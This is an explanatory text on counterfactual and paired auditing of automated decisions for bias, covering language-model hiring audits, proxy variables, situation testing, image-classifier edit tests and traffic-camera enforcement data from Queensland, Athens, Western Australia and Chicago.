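In ordinary records, a person's race is correlated with the roads they use, the jobs they apply for and much that nobody wrote down. In a paired audit, the auditor assigns the names and makes two versions of every letter, one with each name. Everything else is the same in the two versions, including things the auditor never thought of. In the notation of the camera diagram, the auditor observes both f(1, w, z, u) and f(0, w, z, u). Ignorability therefore holds by design, and the auditor doesn't have to assume it, as was necessary with the drivers.

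This protection against confounding lasts only as long as each case is compared with its own copy. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a side experiment on whether rewording the instructions changed how language models judged job applicants. With the new wording, Black applicants appeared to do 0.32 points worse than White ones. But application quality confounded this comparison, because the Black names in that subsample happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

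The result also covers only the direct effect of the input as presented. If a school held an applicant back because of her race, her weaker grades appear in both versions of the résumé, so the audit doesn't measure that effect. It also doesn't cover who applies or what a human does with the software's answer. The average depends on which cases the auditor chooses. If they come from the system's real workload, it corresponds to the 2.1-point figure in the red-car example, which is the direct effect at the speeds people actually drove. Using invented cases may give a lot of weight to situations that rarely arise.

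### Deciding what counts as the attribute

"Changing only the sex" of an applicant is ambiguous because a résumé can reveal sex in several ways. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions than for the female versions.

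The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. One woman was described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while her male counterpart was "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues added such wording because people often describe women and men in these terms. If sex influences how people describe an applicant, the description is a mediator, and the salary gap combines a direct effect with an indirect one.

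They separated the effect of the name line from that of the wording by taking 300 of the résumés and also putting the male name, title and pronouns on the female wording, and the female ones on the male wording. With all four combinations, the full gap is the sum of the two effects. Each effect is averaged over both versions of the other, so any part of the gap that needs both causes is split evenly between them. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and role. The male name line detectably raised it in four of the eight, where it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who reported the full gap as the direct effect of a name would have given a figure roughly two to three times too large.

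### How much a null result shows

A study of charitable aid claimed that the same language models favour minority applicants when they rate aid requests one at a time, but penalise some of them when they rank requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this claim and extended the question to hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting any data. In each field, they combined 12 profiles with 40 names signalling race and gender. Five models gave ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions, and rankings of four candidates, in a total of 40,726 requests.

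None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average even if names had no effect. The claimed reversal did not appear either. Asking for a ranking instead of a rating changed the result for Black job applicants by 0.01, with a range of −0.15 to 0.17.

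A null result means little if the audit could not have detected a real difference, so Vohra and Ravikiran altered the triage rankings by known amounts and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though it could not distinguish the smaller one from zero. After collecting more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring of more than 0.052 places, a limit below the largest penalty in the charity study. For lending and triage, they could rule out only much larger penalties.

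A candidate's position in the list affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The estimates are too uncertain to say that position matters more than race, but an auditor who always listed the White candidate first could easily have mistaken an effect of position for an effect of race.

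Another problem was that the models always tied four candidates with otherwise identical profiles, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These rankings therefore did not show how the models treat candidates whose profiles differ. Vohra and Ravikiran instead mixed stronger and weaker applications, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models then identified the test only 2% of the time.

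Young and Matthews also found no difference that remained after correction in the 1,386 comparisons of their main study. In November 2026 they ran 24 configurations of 17 models, and signalled each patient's race and sex either by stating them or through a name. In every comparison, they could rule out an average difference of more than one point on a pain scale of 0 to 10. Their results on opioids were much less conclusive. In their smaller first study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid, which would be a very large disparity in a hospital.

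The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's. A hospital can therefore learn very little from an audit of one configuration about a different one it installs later.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree less about race than they appear to. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the résumé audit that significantly favoured White names, and the only one from 2023. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, although two of those gaps were not significant after correction. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but one model is weak evidence about a generation. Vohra and Ravikiran tested mostly newer models and found a callback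 gap of −0.2 points, with a range of −0.5 to 0.2. Before they corrected for multiple tests, the models' ratings slightly favoured Black applicants, by 0.047 points out of 5.

The two studies still conflict somewhat. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a one-point gap in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran's range excludes a gap that large, but only for the average of five models, so a real one-point gap in one model could disappear in the average. They also used 12 profiles, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of job advertisements.

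The two audits found gender differences in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues found that ten of the twelve later models with gender results were more likely to offer women an interview, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in every model. A DeepSeek model was among those favoring women in the first audit and men in the second. The obvious explanation is that the audits measured different things, since an employer can interview more women and still offer them less. Keita and colleagues also included the gendered wording in their versions, while Gao and colleagues did not.

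The results may also depend on how realistic the prompts are, and most of these were short and artificial. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the hiring process produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. An agency that audits its appeals software should use its own prompts and letters, even if the published audits are reassuring.

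### Why deleting the attribute leaves its proxies

An agency that fails a paired audit might delete the driver's name and race before the software processes the record. The decision would then never change in a paired audit of race, because the two inputs would be identical. But the software can still treat racial groups differently through proxies, which are features that indirectly reveal an attribute.

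Suppose officials used to grant 60% of appeals from group 1 and 40% from group 0, for equally good letters. The groups are the same size, and each has its own postcode, where 90% of its members live. The other 10% live in the other group's postcode. The agency trains a model on these decisions, giving it each driver's postcode but not their group. In group 1's postcode, the model learns a grant rate of 90% × 60% + 10% × 40% = 58%, and in the other postcode it learns 42%. Its predictions average 56.4% for group 1 and 43.6% for group 0. Deleting the attribute has narrowed the gap from 20 points to 12.8, but most of the officials' bias still affects drivers through their postcodes.

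Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a simple scoring model on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing a job applicant. The audit reset each person's sex, race and age group to those of a supposedly favoured group and ran the model again. This changed 8.0% of the decisions. Women originally advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. After Barach replaced every changed decision with its counterfactual, the ratio rose to 0.449, still well below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The rest of the gap came through education, working hours and type of employer. A second model, trained on the COMPAS data from Broward County, showed the same pattern, with its racial ratio rising from 0.645 to 0.703.

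Those remaining features may be legitimate. Education is a plausible reason to hire someone, but a postcode is a poor reason to refuse an appeal. The audit can't show which features are legitimate, but the auditor can use it to test any proxy they specify, for example by changing the postcode in the letter just as they changed the name.

Barach's main aim was to find the individual decisions that an attribute had changed, so that human reviewers could start with those. The size of the change in a person's score predicted whether the decision changed, rating 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because both changes come from the same two runs of the model, so an auditor who knows the change in score already knows whether the decision changed.

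In the Adult results, only 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so the other 7.1% that changed must have gone from acceptance to rejection. In a model of this kind, moving people to a favoured group should never turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the model must have given the supposedly favoured group the lower score for at least one of the three attributes. The choice of new value for an attribute can therefore matter as much as the decision to change it.

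### Counterfactual situation testing

An auditor can use situation testing to check one person's complaint against a set of past decisions. If the complainant is a woman, the auditor finds equal numbers of women and men similar to her and compares the share of each group that the system rejected. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, object that this ignores how her sex may have affected her circumstances. If her sex has lowered her salary, for example, men with the same salary are not really in her position.

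Their alternative begins with a causal model of how sex affects salary and savings. From this they calculate what the complainant would have earned and saved as a man, and look for men similar to that imaginary man. She is still compared with women like herself, so the test is:

Difference = share of rejections among women like her − share among men like her counterfactual

If the difference exceeds an agreed tolerance, the auditor has a potential case of discrimination. Comparing groups instead of using one hypothetical man also gives a confidence interval, which courts often want.

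Alvarez and Ruggieri simulated a bank that approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank never uses the applicant's sex, but in the simulation being a woman lowers an applicant's salary and balance. With groups of 15, ordinary situation testing found 55 potential cases of discrimination among 1,712 women, while the counterfactual version found 288.

Changing only the applicant's sex in the input would have found none of the 288 cases, because the bank's formula does not use sex. All 288 are therefore indirect effects, which Alvarez and Ruggieri were looking for. The 55 cases that ordinary situation testing found are more troubling, because that method is supposed to compare people in the same financial position. It only finds the nearest matches, and the men in those cases were slightly richer. Under the bank's formula, the women's side averages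 about $224,800, just below the threshold, and the men's about $227,900, just above it. Most of the 55 were nevertheless statistically significant. Running a case again with only one attribute changed avoids this problem, because the two inputs are otherwise identical.

The counterfactual version is only as good as its causal model, which has to specify how much being a woman lowers a salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no such model is uniquely correct, and treat the model as something for experts and the people affected to agree on.

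### When the auditor sees only inputs and outputs

Many companies will not let an outsider run their software. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents CONDOR, a test for this situation that Ferrara developed with three co-authors. The auditor has a finished ranking of people, their protected attributes, and the features that should determine their places. CONDOR tests whether the attributes still help to predict the ranking after accounting for those features.

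CONDOR uses the legitimate features to predict both the ranking and the attributes, allowing for nonlinear as well as linear relationships, and removes the predicted part of each. It then measures how strongly the remaining parts are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether the score could be due to chance, the auditor generates many sets of made-up attributes that fit each person's features but have no further connection with the ranking. If fewer than 5% of these sets score as high as the real attributes, the auditor rejects chance as an explanation.

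A second test, which ignores the features, shows whether the attribute and the ranking are related at all. Ferrara combines the two results:

| | Unrelated among people with the same features | Related among people with the same features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unrelated overall** | No influence | Impossible under the assumptions |
| **Related overall** | Indirect influence | Direct influence |

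As a check, Ferrara and co-authors replaced the protected attributes in the Adult and COMPAS data with random numbers. CONDOR correctly found no influence, while two of the three rival tests wrongly reported one. With the real attributes, CONDOR reported a direct influence of race in the Adult data. The "ranking" there was the dataset's record of who had a high income, so this finding is about American incomes, not about any software.

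The labels in the table can be wrong if the auditor lacks any feature that the ranking system used. Suppose an employer also read references that the auditor doesn't have, and the references differ between groups. CONDOR could then report a direct influence of race when the employer had relied only on the references. An auditor who can run the system again avoids this problem because the references stay the same in both versions of the input.

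### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have got someone a different decision, such as "you would have passed had your speed been lower". It is found by starting from a different decision and searching for a change that would produce it. A counterfactual audit is similar, but it starts by changing one attribute and then checks whether the decision changes. Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that the kind of counterfactual used in an audit does not require the decision to change.

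The faulty camera described earlier tickets grey cars going more than 10 km/h over the limit and red cars going more than 5 over. The driver of a red car going 7 over could get an accurate explanation that driving 2 km/h slower would have avoided the ticket. Because this explanation changes only the speed and not the colour, the driver wouldn't learn from it that a grey car at the same speed would not have been ticketed.

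## Testing what a camera sees

An auditor can change the name on a driver's appeal letter, but a photograph has no single field to edit. The driver's skin, sleeves, hair and build are spread over thousands of pixels, next to the phone or seatbelt that the software has to find. An attribute can directly affect a camera's decision in three places, and each needs its own test.

| Where the attribute could enter | Test | What stays the same |
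| --- | --- | --- |
| The sensor, which takes the measurement or photograph | Staged drives past a working camera | Whether there is an offence, the lane, the speed and, as far as possible, the light |
| The image classifier, which flags photographs | Stored photographs run again with one feature edited | Every pixel outside the edit |
| The human reviewer | Photographs with features masked or altered at random | The rest of the photograph |

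### Speed cameras

With a fixed threshold, two cars with the same reading at the same site get the same result. Colour or race can therefore directly affect the outcome only by changing the reading, how legible the number plate is, or what a person does with the case afterwards.

A speed camera's accuracy limits the size of the effect through its reading. Speed cameras are typically accurate to within 1 km/h up to 100 km/h, and to within 1% above that, according to *Harnessing AI* (Brown and Raj, 2026), an article on Queensland's seatbelt cameras. Testers check them against vehicles travelling at known speeds, and every camera has a calibration certificate.

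Suppose a camera is accurate to within 1 km/h and tickets every reading above 70 km/h. Only cars with a true speed between 69 and 71 could get a ticket in one colour but not in another. If 8 of every 1,000 cars go past at those speeds, the direct effect of colour on the ticket rate through the reading is at most 0.8 percentage points. This limit assumes that the accuracy figure holds for every colour, which an auditor can check by repeating the calibration runs with red and grey cars of the same model. The limit also leaves out cars for which the camera gets no reading.

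Plates need a separate check because an unreadable plate means no ticket, and a misread one can send the ticket to a stranger. An auditor could put the same plates on cars of different colours and count the failures at different times of day.

### Driving past a phone camera

Phone and seatbelt cameras leave much more room for an effect, partly because of the light they use. According to Brown and Raj, Queensland's cameras need very short exposures to avoid blur, and there is often too little daylight for that. The cameras therefore supply infrared light and photograph through an infrared filter. The greyscale picture shows how strongly each surface reflects infrared, so a jacket that looks black to a person may appear bright. An auditor who picks a dark shirt and a light shirt by eye might be testing two shirts that appear the same grey to the camera. Skin tones also differ less in near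 infrared than in visible light, because melanin absorbs less of it.

Sunlight can still white out parts of the picture. Brown and Raj reviewed photographs from fines that drivers had posted on social media, and found that the passenger's side was often so overexposed that a belt there might not show up. They also cite researchers abroad who found that detection works poorly for light-coloured vehicles in bright light, so paint colour could matter here too. Another team excluded photographs taken between noon and 3 p.m. from its validation study because of reflections, so its accuracy figure doesn't cover the hours when paint colour may matter most.

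An auditor can test the sensor and the software together by sending drivers past a working camera on a closed road. On some runs the drivers wear their belts correctly and hold nothing, and on others they hold a dummy phone, so the auditor knows the right answer for every run. The drivers change shirts between runs in a random order, so that the movement of the sun doesn't favour one shirt. Drivers can't change their skin tone between runs, so a test of skin tone needs many drivers in each group, or it may pick up differences in height or posture instead.

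The number of runs needed depends on the kind of error. Queensland's 2024 counts imply that the software wrongly flagged about 1.2% of its assessments, if the vendor's reviewers were right about the photographs they dropped. An auditor would need about 2,300 runs in each shirt to have an 80% chance of telling a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 2%. If the camera caught 90% of phones held against a light sleeve and 80% of those held against a dark one, about 200 runs with each sleeve would give the same chance of detecting the difference. Staged drives are therefore a practical way to study missed offences, which the state's reviewers never see. For false alarms, rerunning stored photographs is much cheaper.

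### Editing a stored photograph

An auditor with access to the classifier can edit the skin or sleeves in a stored photograph and run both versions through it, as with the two names on a letter. The sample has to include photographs that the software did not flag. Queensland's system deletes those after a short time, so the auditor would have to arrange for the state to keep some.

It is difficult to change only the skin tone in an image. A hand holding a phone reflects some light onto it, and has highlights on the knuckles and shadows between the fingers. Darkening all the skin by the same amount leaves the light reflected onto the phone unchanged and gives the highlights the wrong brightness. It may also leave a faint outline where the skin meets the sleeve. The classifier could respond to any of these artefacts. Asking an image generator for the same driver with darker skin is worse, because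 the pose, background and lighting can also change.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead an auditor. Xu audited four programs that score how good a picture looks, which developers use to filter training data for image generators. The same method would work on a traffic camera's classifier. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated ones, lightened and darkened only the skin by up to 15 points on a standard lightness scale, and compared the new scores with each picture's original score.

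On the generated faces, the program LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores when the skin was darker and lower scores when it was lighter. The difference between the two directions, which Xu calls the asymmetry, was −0.211. An auditor who had only those pictures would have concluded that the scores strongly favored darker skin. On the real photographs, the asymmetry was +0.032 (95% range 0.005 to 0.059), a difference in favor of lighter skin and less than a sixth as large. The main effect of editing the real faces was to lower their scores, whether the skin was made darker or lighter.

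Xu attributes the result on generated faces to the way the image generator renders different skin tones. Such differences are a good reason to distrust comparisons between separate generated pictures, but they are a weaker explanation here because each edited picture was compared with its own original. The generated set was also narrow, with only three scenes and three random starting points per scene, each repeated in six skin tones.

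Xu compared generated and real faces on three measures for each of the four programs. Only four of the twelve comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions. Three of those came from HPSv2, and none came from PickScore. An auditor who tests a camera on generated drivers therefore can't assume that either the direction or the size of an effect will hold for real drivers.

HPSv2 is also a real example of an effect on decisions that is larger than the scores suggest. Its asymmetry was smaller than 0.003 on both sets of faces, and Xu treats that as negligible. But when Xu had the program pick the best of four pictures, its choices shifted towards darker skin on generated faces, by 14.3 degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, and towards lighter skin on real ones, by 4.3 degrees. (The programs don't share a scoring scale, so 0.003 may be less trivial than it looks.)

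### An edit that leaves the skin alone

Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, to test whether the programs were reacting to skin or to editing. This control edit lowered the LAION-Aesthetics score 0.81 times as much as the skin edit did (range 0.54 to 1.19), and the PickScore score 1.22 times as much (range 0.91 to 1.62). Both ranges include 1, so neither program detectably penalised changes to skin more than changes to the rest of the image.

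Xu also checked that the edits kept all skin pixels within the range of displayable colours, since going outside it would have destroyed detail. On real faces, a standard measure of skin tone moved steadily in the intended direction 97.6% of the time. Blurring the pictures gave very different results from changing their lightness. Blur lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores about six times as much as the skin edit did, while strong blur raised PickScore scores. The control therefore has to be the same kind of edit as the one being tested.

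An auditor could use the same control on a camera system that detects drivers holding phones. Suppose the software flags 100 of 10,000 photographs of drivers who aren't holding phones. When the auditor darkens the drivers' hands, it flags 160. When the auditor instead darkens an equally large patch of upholstery by the same amount, it flags 150. Darkening the hands added 60 false alarms, but darkening the upholstery added 50, so only about 10 of the 60 look like an effect of skin tone.

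The subtraction assumes that editing the hands and editing the seat disturb the software equally. That is doubtful for a phone detector, which probably depends much more on the pixels around the hands than on the seat. The auditor should try several control patches, including some right beside the hands, and should also lighten the hands. If lightening and darkening both add false alarms, the software is probably reacting to the editing.

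Some attributes can't be edited cleanly. Xu also made people's torsos wider and narrower by stretching the picture. The scores fell as the stretching increased (a correlation of −0.396) but had almost no correlation with measured body width (+0.004). Xu concludes that an attribute is suitable for this kind of audit only if the edit can leave the rest of the picture unchanged, the edit is reversible and nearly free of artefacts, and the auditor can reliably measure the attribute afterwards. Body width met none of these conditions, whereas skin lightness met all three.

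Body shape is a likely source of error for seatbelt cameras. Based on the transport department's published examples, Brown and Raj suspect that reviewers expect a belt to cross the body in a straight line at 45 degrees. A belt is likely to sit that way only on a flat chest, with the anchor above the shoulder. Short people, pregnant women, women with larger breasts and heavier people may all wear a belt correctly at some other angle. Nearly three quarters of Queensland's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, not for leaving it off. Brown and Raj didn't test whether body shape causes wrongful fines, but researchers could do so by staging drives with correctly belted people of many builds.

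### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers and the rules they apply can each introduce their own effects. Brown and Raj report that if a Queensland reviewer can't see the belt over a passenger's shoulder, the reviewer treats it as under the arm, and the driver gets a fine. Under that rule, anything that hides a belt counts against the driver. Clothing that reflects infrared about as well as the belt can hide the belt's edges, and a scarf or hijab may cover it completely.

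In the camera diagram, W is whether the passenger is actually wearing the belt correctly. If a hijab covers a correctly worn belt and the driver is fined, the hijab has directly affected the decision. In an audit by religion, this would also count as a direct effect of religion, because the effect does not pass through any offence.

To test reviewers, an auditor can slip altered photographs into their ordinary queue and remove the test cases before any fines go out. The auditor randomly assigns each reviewer either the original or a version with, say, the face blurred or the sleeves recoloured. No reviewer should get both versions, because they might recognise the photograph. The auditor should also send the same version of some photographs to two reviewers, to measure how often they disagree when the photographs are identical.

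The 2024 privacy assessment for the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads suggested that the revenue office revisit and document its decision on whether to use its blurring software. A randomised trial would give the office some evidence for that decision.

Blurring may make every photograph harder to judge, so the auditor has to look at the gap between groups as well as the overall rate. Suppose reviewers confirm 6% of flagged photographs from one group and 4% from another. When the faces are blurred, they confirm 4.5% and 3.5%. The gap falls from 2 points to 1, so one point depended on what the blur hid. The remaining point could come from a real difference in offending, or from skin that the reviewers still had to see because it was next to the phone.

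Errors by the software and the reviewers can also compound. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent drivers in light shirts and 2% of those in dark shirts, and reviewers then wrongly confirm 5% of the light-shirt cases and 10% of the dark-shirt ones. The shares of innocent drivers who get fines are:

- Light shirts: 1% × 5% = 0.05%
- Dark shirts: 2% × 10% = 0.2%

In this example, a dark shirt doubles the risk of error at each stage, and so quadruples the risk of a wrongful fine. New South Wales has proposed letting the software decide without a human check, according to WhichCar. Here, that would make a dark shirt double the risk of a wrongful fine instead of quadrupling it, but the risk would rise to 2% with a dark shirt and 1% without one. The gap between them would grow from 0.15 percentage points to 1.

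### Errors in Athens and Western Australia

Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* describes a pilot in Athens in which the software mistook dark objects for phones and failed to distinguish seatbelts from dark shirts. It also misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear, and generated notices for unbelted passengers in empty seats. In each case, an irrelevant feature changed the software's output.

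How often they happened is less clear. Leaked figures show that the cameras generated about 13,000 citations in April and May 2026, and that police reviewed 5,500 of them and upheld 400. Police therefore rejected 93% of the citations they reviewed, but 3,800 of those rejected were for average speed, which Greek law doesn't yet allow the authorities to enforce. Another 1,300 were for phones, seatbelts and similar offences. Without the average-speed citations, police upheld at most 400 of 1,700, or 24%. The official figures are much more favourable. The authorities confirmed 2,453 citations between late March and late May, drivers objected to 420 of them, and the state accepted 52 objections, mostly for medical emergencies. Those 52 exclude any errors that police had already caught or that drivers didn't contest.

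Western Australia's withdrawn fines are even harder to interpret. 4X4 Australia reported that drivers there challenged 3,381 fines between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, and that the state withdrew 2,043 of them. That is 60% of the challenges but about 4% of the more than 53,000 seatbelt fines issued. Neither figure is the camera's error rate, because many of the fines concerned passengers, particularly children in incorrectly fitted restraints, and the state may have withdrawn some of these out of sympathy for the driver even though the software had read the photograph correctly.

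Drivers who simply paid aren't counted among the withdrawals. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), a statement attacking the state government, asks what the government will tell these drivers now that other people's identical fines have been withdrawn. Their absence also affects an audit, because a group that challenges its fines more often than another will have more of them withdrawn, even if the camera treats both groups alike. According to 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), the state was due to start using four fixed cameras to fine drivers on 1 December 2026, despite objections from a campaign group that says the cameras penalise innocent drivers.

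Tests with edited photographs cannot find a fault in how penalties are applied. GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program* (2023) describes a design fault in Queensland's system that wrongly gave drivers double demerit points for passengers' seatbelt offences between November 2021 and August 2023. Some drivers lost their licences as a result.

### The error rates Queensland has disclosed

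Queensland has disclosed no error rates in its answers to Parliament. In February 2025, the MP Michael Berkman asked the transport minister for the software's false positive and false negative rates, and for the share of fines that drivers had successfully contested. The minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains no figures. The minister said the transport department no longer holds the procedures for seatbelt enforcement and referred Berkman to the Treasurer. Berkman asked the Treasurer the same questions that April, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice* (2025), with an answer due on 2 May.

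The department has been no more open with campaigners. *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*, from the civil liberties group QCCL, quotes the department's assurance that the cameras undergo "comprehensive accuracy checks before and during deployments". The department added that it could not release the supplier's commercially sensitive information.

Brown and Raj could find accuracy figures only for similar systems abroad, where researchers reported 91.9% to 98.9%. These figures are less reassuring than they look because offences are rare. If offences are as rare as Queensland's fines suggest, software that never flagged anyone would be right in more than 99.9% of assessments. An auditor needs separate rates of false alarms and missed offences for each group of drivers. In May 2026, Brown and Raj wrote that there were no public data on either rate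 for Acusensus's systems, so there could be no public breakdown by skin tone or clothing.

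## What ticket and driving records show

An auditor needs the operator's cooperation to stage drives past a working camera or rerun its photographs. Researchers without that cooperation usually use ticket records, which many governments release on request. They have used these records mostly to look for racial discrimination by police officers, and less often to study cameras.

### The denominator problem

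Ticket records include only the drivers who got tickets, not those who drove past without getting one, so they give the numerator of a ticket rate but not the denominator.

Suppose a city sends 300 tickets to drivers in group 1 and 100 to drivers in group 0. The ratio of 3 is a product of three other ratios:

Ratio of tickets = ratio of passes × ratio of speeding rates × ratio of ticket rates among speeders

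Group 1 might drive past the cameras three times as often as the other group. Or both groups might drive past equally often, but group 1 might speed three times as often. Or the groups might drive identically, but the cameras might be three times as likely to ticket a speeder from group 1. Only the last is a direct effect, and the 400 tickets could look the same in all three cases.

The people who live in a city aren't necessarily the people who speed there, so dividing each group's tickets by its number of residents may not give a fair comparison. Quintanar (2017), in *Man vs. machine*, calls this the denominator problem, meaning that the comparison population is not the one the police saw.

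### The record an audit would need

To separate the three ratios, an auditor needs a record of every passing vehicle, with or without a ticket.

| What to record | Place in the diagram | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed, or what the driver was really doing with the phone or belt | W | Differences in driving look like differences in treatment |
| Race, paint colour or another attribute | A | There are no groups to compare |
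| Site and lane | Z | Groups that use different roads seem to get different treatment |
| Date and time | Z | Night drivers get compared with commuters |
| Light, weather and traffic | Z | Glare or rain can pass for an effect of the attribute |
| The machine's output, including failed readings | A step towards Y | The auditor can't tell the software's errors from the reviewers' |
| Each reviewer's decision | A step towards Y | The auditor can't see whom the reviewers let off |

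The last two rows matter because reviewers discard many camera events. In Chicago, vendors and then the city's finance department review every event that triggers a camera. They judged only 28% of speed-camera events in 2019 to be enforceable violations, according to *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the city. A file of tickets leaves out the other 72%, so it can't show whether reviewers dismissed more cases from one group than another.

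A speed camera could record most of these fields. Race is difficult to record, even for police, because officers often write down their own impression. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* examined drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. For 9% of them, officers had recorded different races at different stops, usually Hispanic at one and white at another. An audit of an officer should still use that officer's impression, because the officer can react only to the race they perceive. For an audit of image-recognition software, measured skin tone may be more useful than the officer's impression or the race the driver reports.

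### Tickets per household in Chicago

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, analysed the 3.1 million camera tickets that Chicago sent to its residents between 2015 and 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the city's households and got 38% of the tickets. Households there averaged about four tickets over the five years, compared with fewer than two in majority-white ZIP codes and more than three in majority-Hispanic ones. In 2020, when fewer Black and Latino workers could work from home, the ticket rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times that in majority-white ones.

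ProPublica divided by households because it had no reliable count of drivers or vehicles in each ZIP code. This is a reasonable way to find out who bears the cost of the fines, but it doesn't show why, because a household with two commuters passes more cameras than one whose members work at home.

Sutton and Tilahun found that speed-camera tickets per household were most common in majority-Black areas. Per passing vehicle, however, cameras in majority-Black areas did not issue significantly more tickets than those in majority-white areas, after adjusting for camera type and nearby road and population density. Cameras in majority-Latino areas issued fewer. The per-vehicle comparison classifies the neighbourhood around the camera rather than the drivers, many of whom live elsewhere, so it can't rule out different treatment of individual drivers.

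Sutton and Tilahun also tried to explain the household figures by how much people drive. They had no mileage data, so they used substitutes such as jobs and children per household, nearby grocery shops, nearby cameras and trips by rideshare drivers. Majority-Black areas still got more tickets per household. Sutton and Tilahun suspect that part of the remaining difference comes from travel their substitutes missed, such as longer trips or routes with more cameras.

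Both studies describe a disparity in who receives tickets. That disparity could combine direct, indirect and confounded effects in any proportions, so neither study measured a direct effect.

### How camera placement creates a disparity

Chicago's cameras are spread roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, according to ProPublica, but the sites are very different. In 2020, a camera beside a steel plant on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, in a majority-Black neighbourhood, issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit. A camera on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer neighbourhood, issued five. The limit was 30 mph at both, but drivers on Montrose have to steer around a concrete island and drive over brightly painted crossings.

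Red-light cameras close to freeways also issue far more tickets. Sutton and Tilahun found that the 13% of red-light cameras within 350 feet of a freeway issued 32% of the red-light tickets. These cameras made up 21% of the red-light cameras in majority-Black areas, compared with 8% in majority-Latino areas and 10% elsewhere.

A camera's hours of operation also affect how many tickets it issues. Cameras near parks run every day from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., while those near schools run for twelve hours on school days. School cameras made up 46% of the speed cameras but issued less than 18% of the speeding tickets. In majority-Latino areas, 71% of the speed cameras were school cameras, about twice the share elsewhere. This may be why cameras in majority-Latino areas issued fewer tickets.

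A hypothetical example shows how large a disparity camera placement alone can cause. Suppose 2% of drivers speed past a camera on a wide road and 0.1% speed past one on a narrow street. The cameras ticket every speeder, and both groups speed equally often at each site. Group 1 makes 80% of its trips past the wide-road camera and 20% past the narrow-street camera, while group 0 does the reverse.

- Group 1's ticket rate is 80% × 2% + 20% × 0.1% = 1.62%.
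- Group 0's ticket rate is 20% × 2% + 80% × 0.1% = 0.48%.

Group 1 gets tickets at more than three times the rate of group 0, but changing a driver's group at either site would never change the camera's decision, so the direct effect is zero. The whole disparity comes from confounding if the auditor treats the choice of road as only correlated with race. If racial segregation determines where people live, and therefore which roads they use, the site is a mediator and the disparity is an indirect effect.

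The choice of camera site can still involve direct discrimination, but an auditor has to test it as a separate decision. The auditor then examines sites instead of cars, and asks whether the agency would have put a camera at a site if the residents had been of another race and the traffic, speeds and crashes had been the same.

In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on police patrols. They compared driving speeds from about 25 million trips in ten American cities with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. The share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood (a correlation of 0.04), so differences in speeding couldn't explain much of the difference in stops.

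Their model predicts the number of speeding stops in each police beat, the small area that a patrol covers, after adjusting for driving time and speeding. On average, a beat with 75% non-white residents had about 20% more stops than one with 25%. In Mesa, Arizona, the model's coefficient implies nearly three times as many. In Houston, it implies about 45% fewer, although that result was not statistically significant in an alternative model. In every city, the police made more than half of their speeding stops in areas with 10% of the population, so the choice of those areas largely determined which groups they stopped. A fixed camera concentrates enforcement even more, because it covers only one stretch of road.

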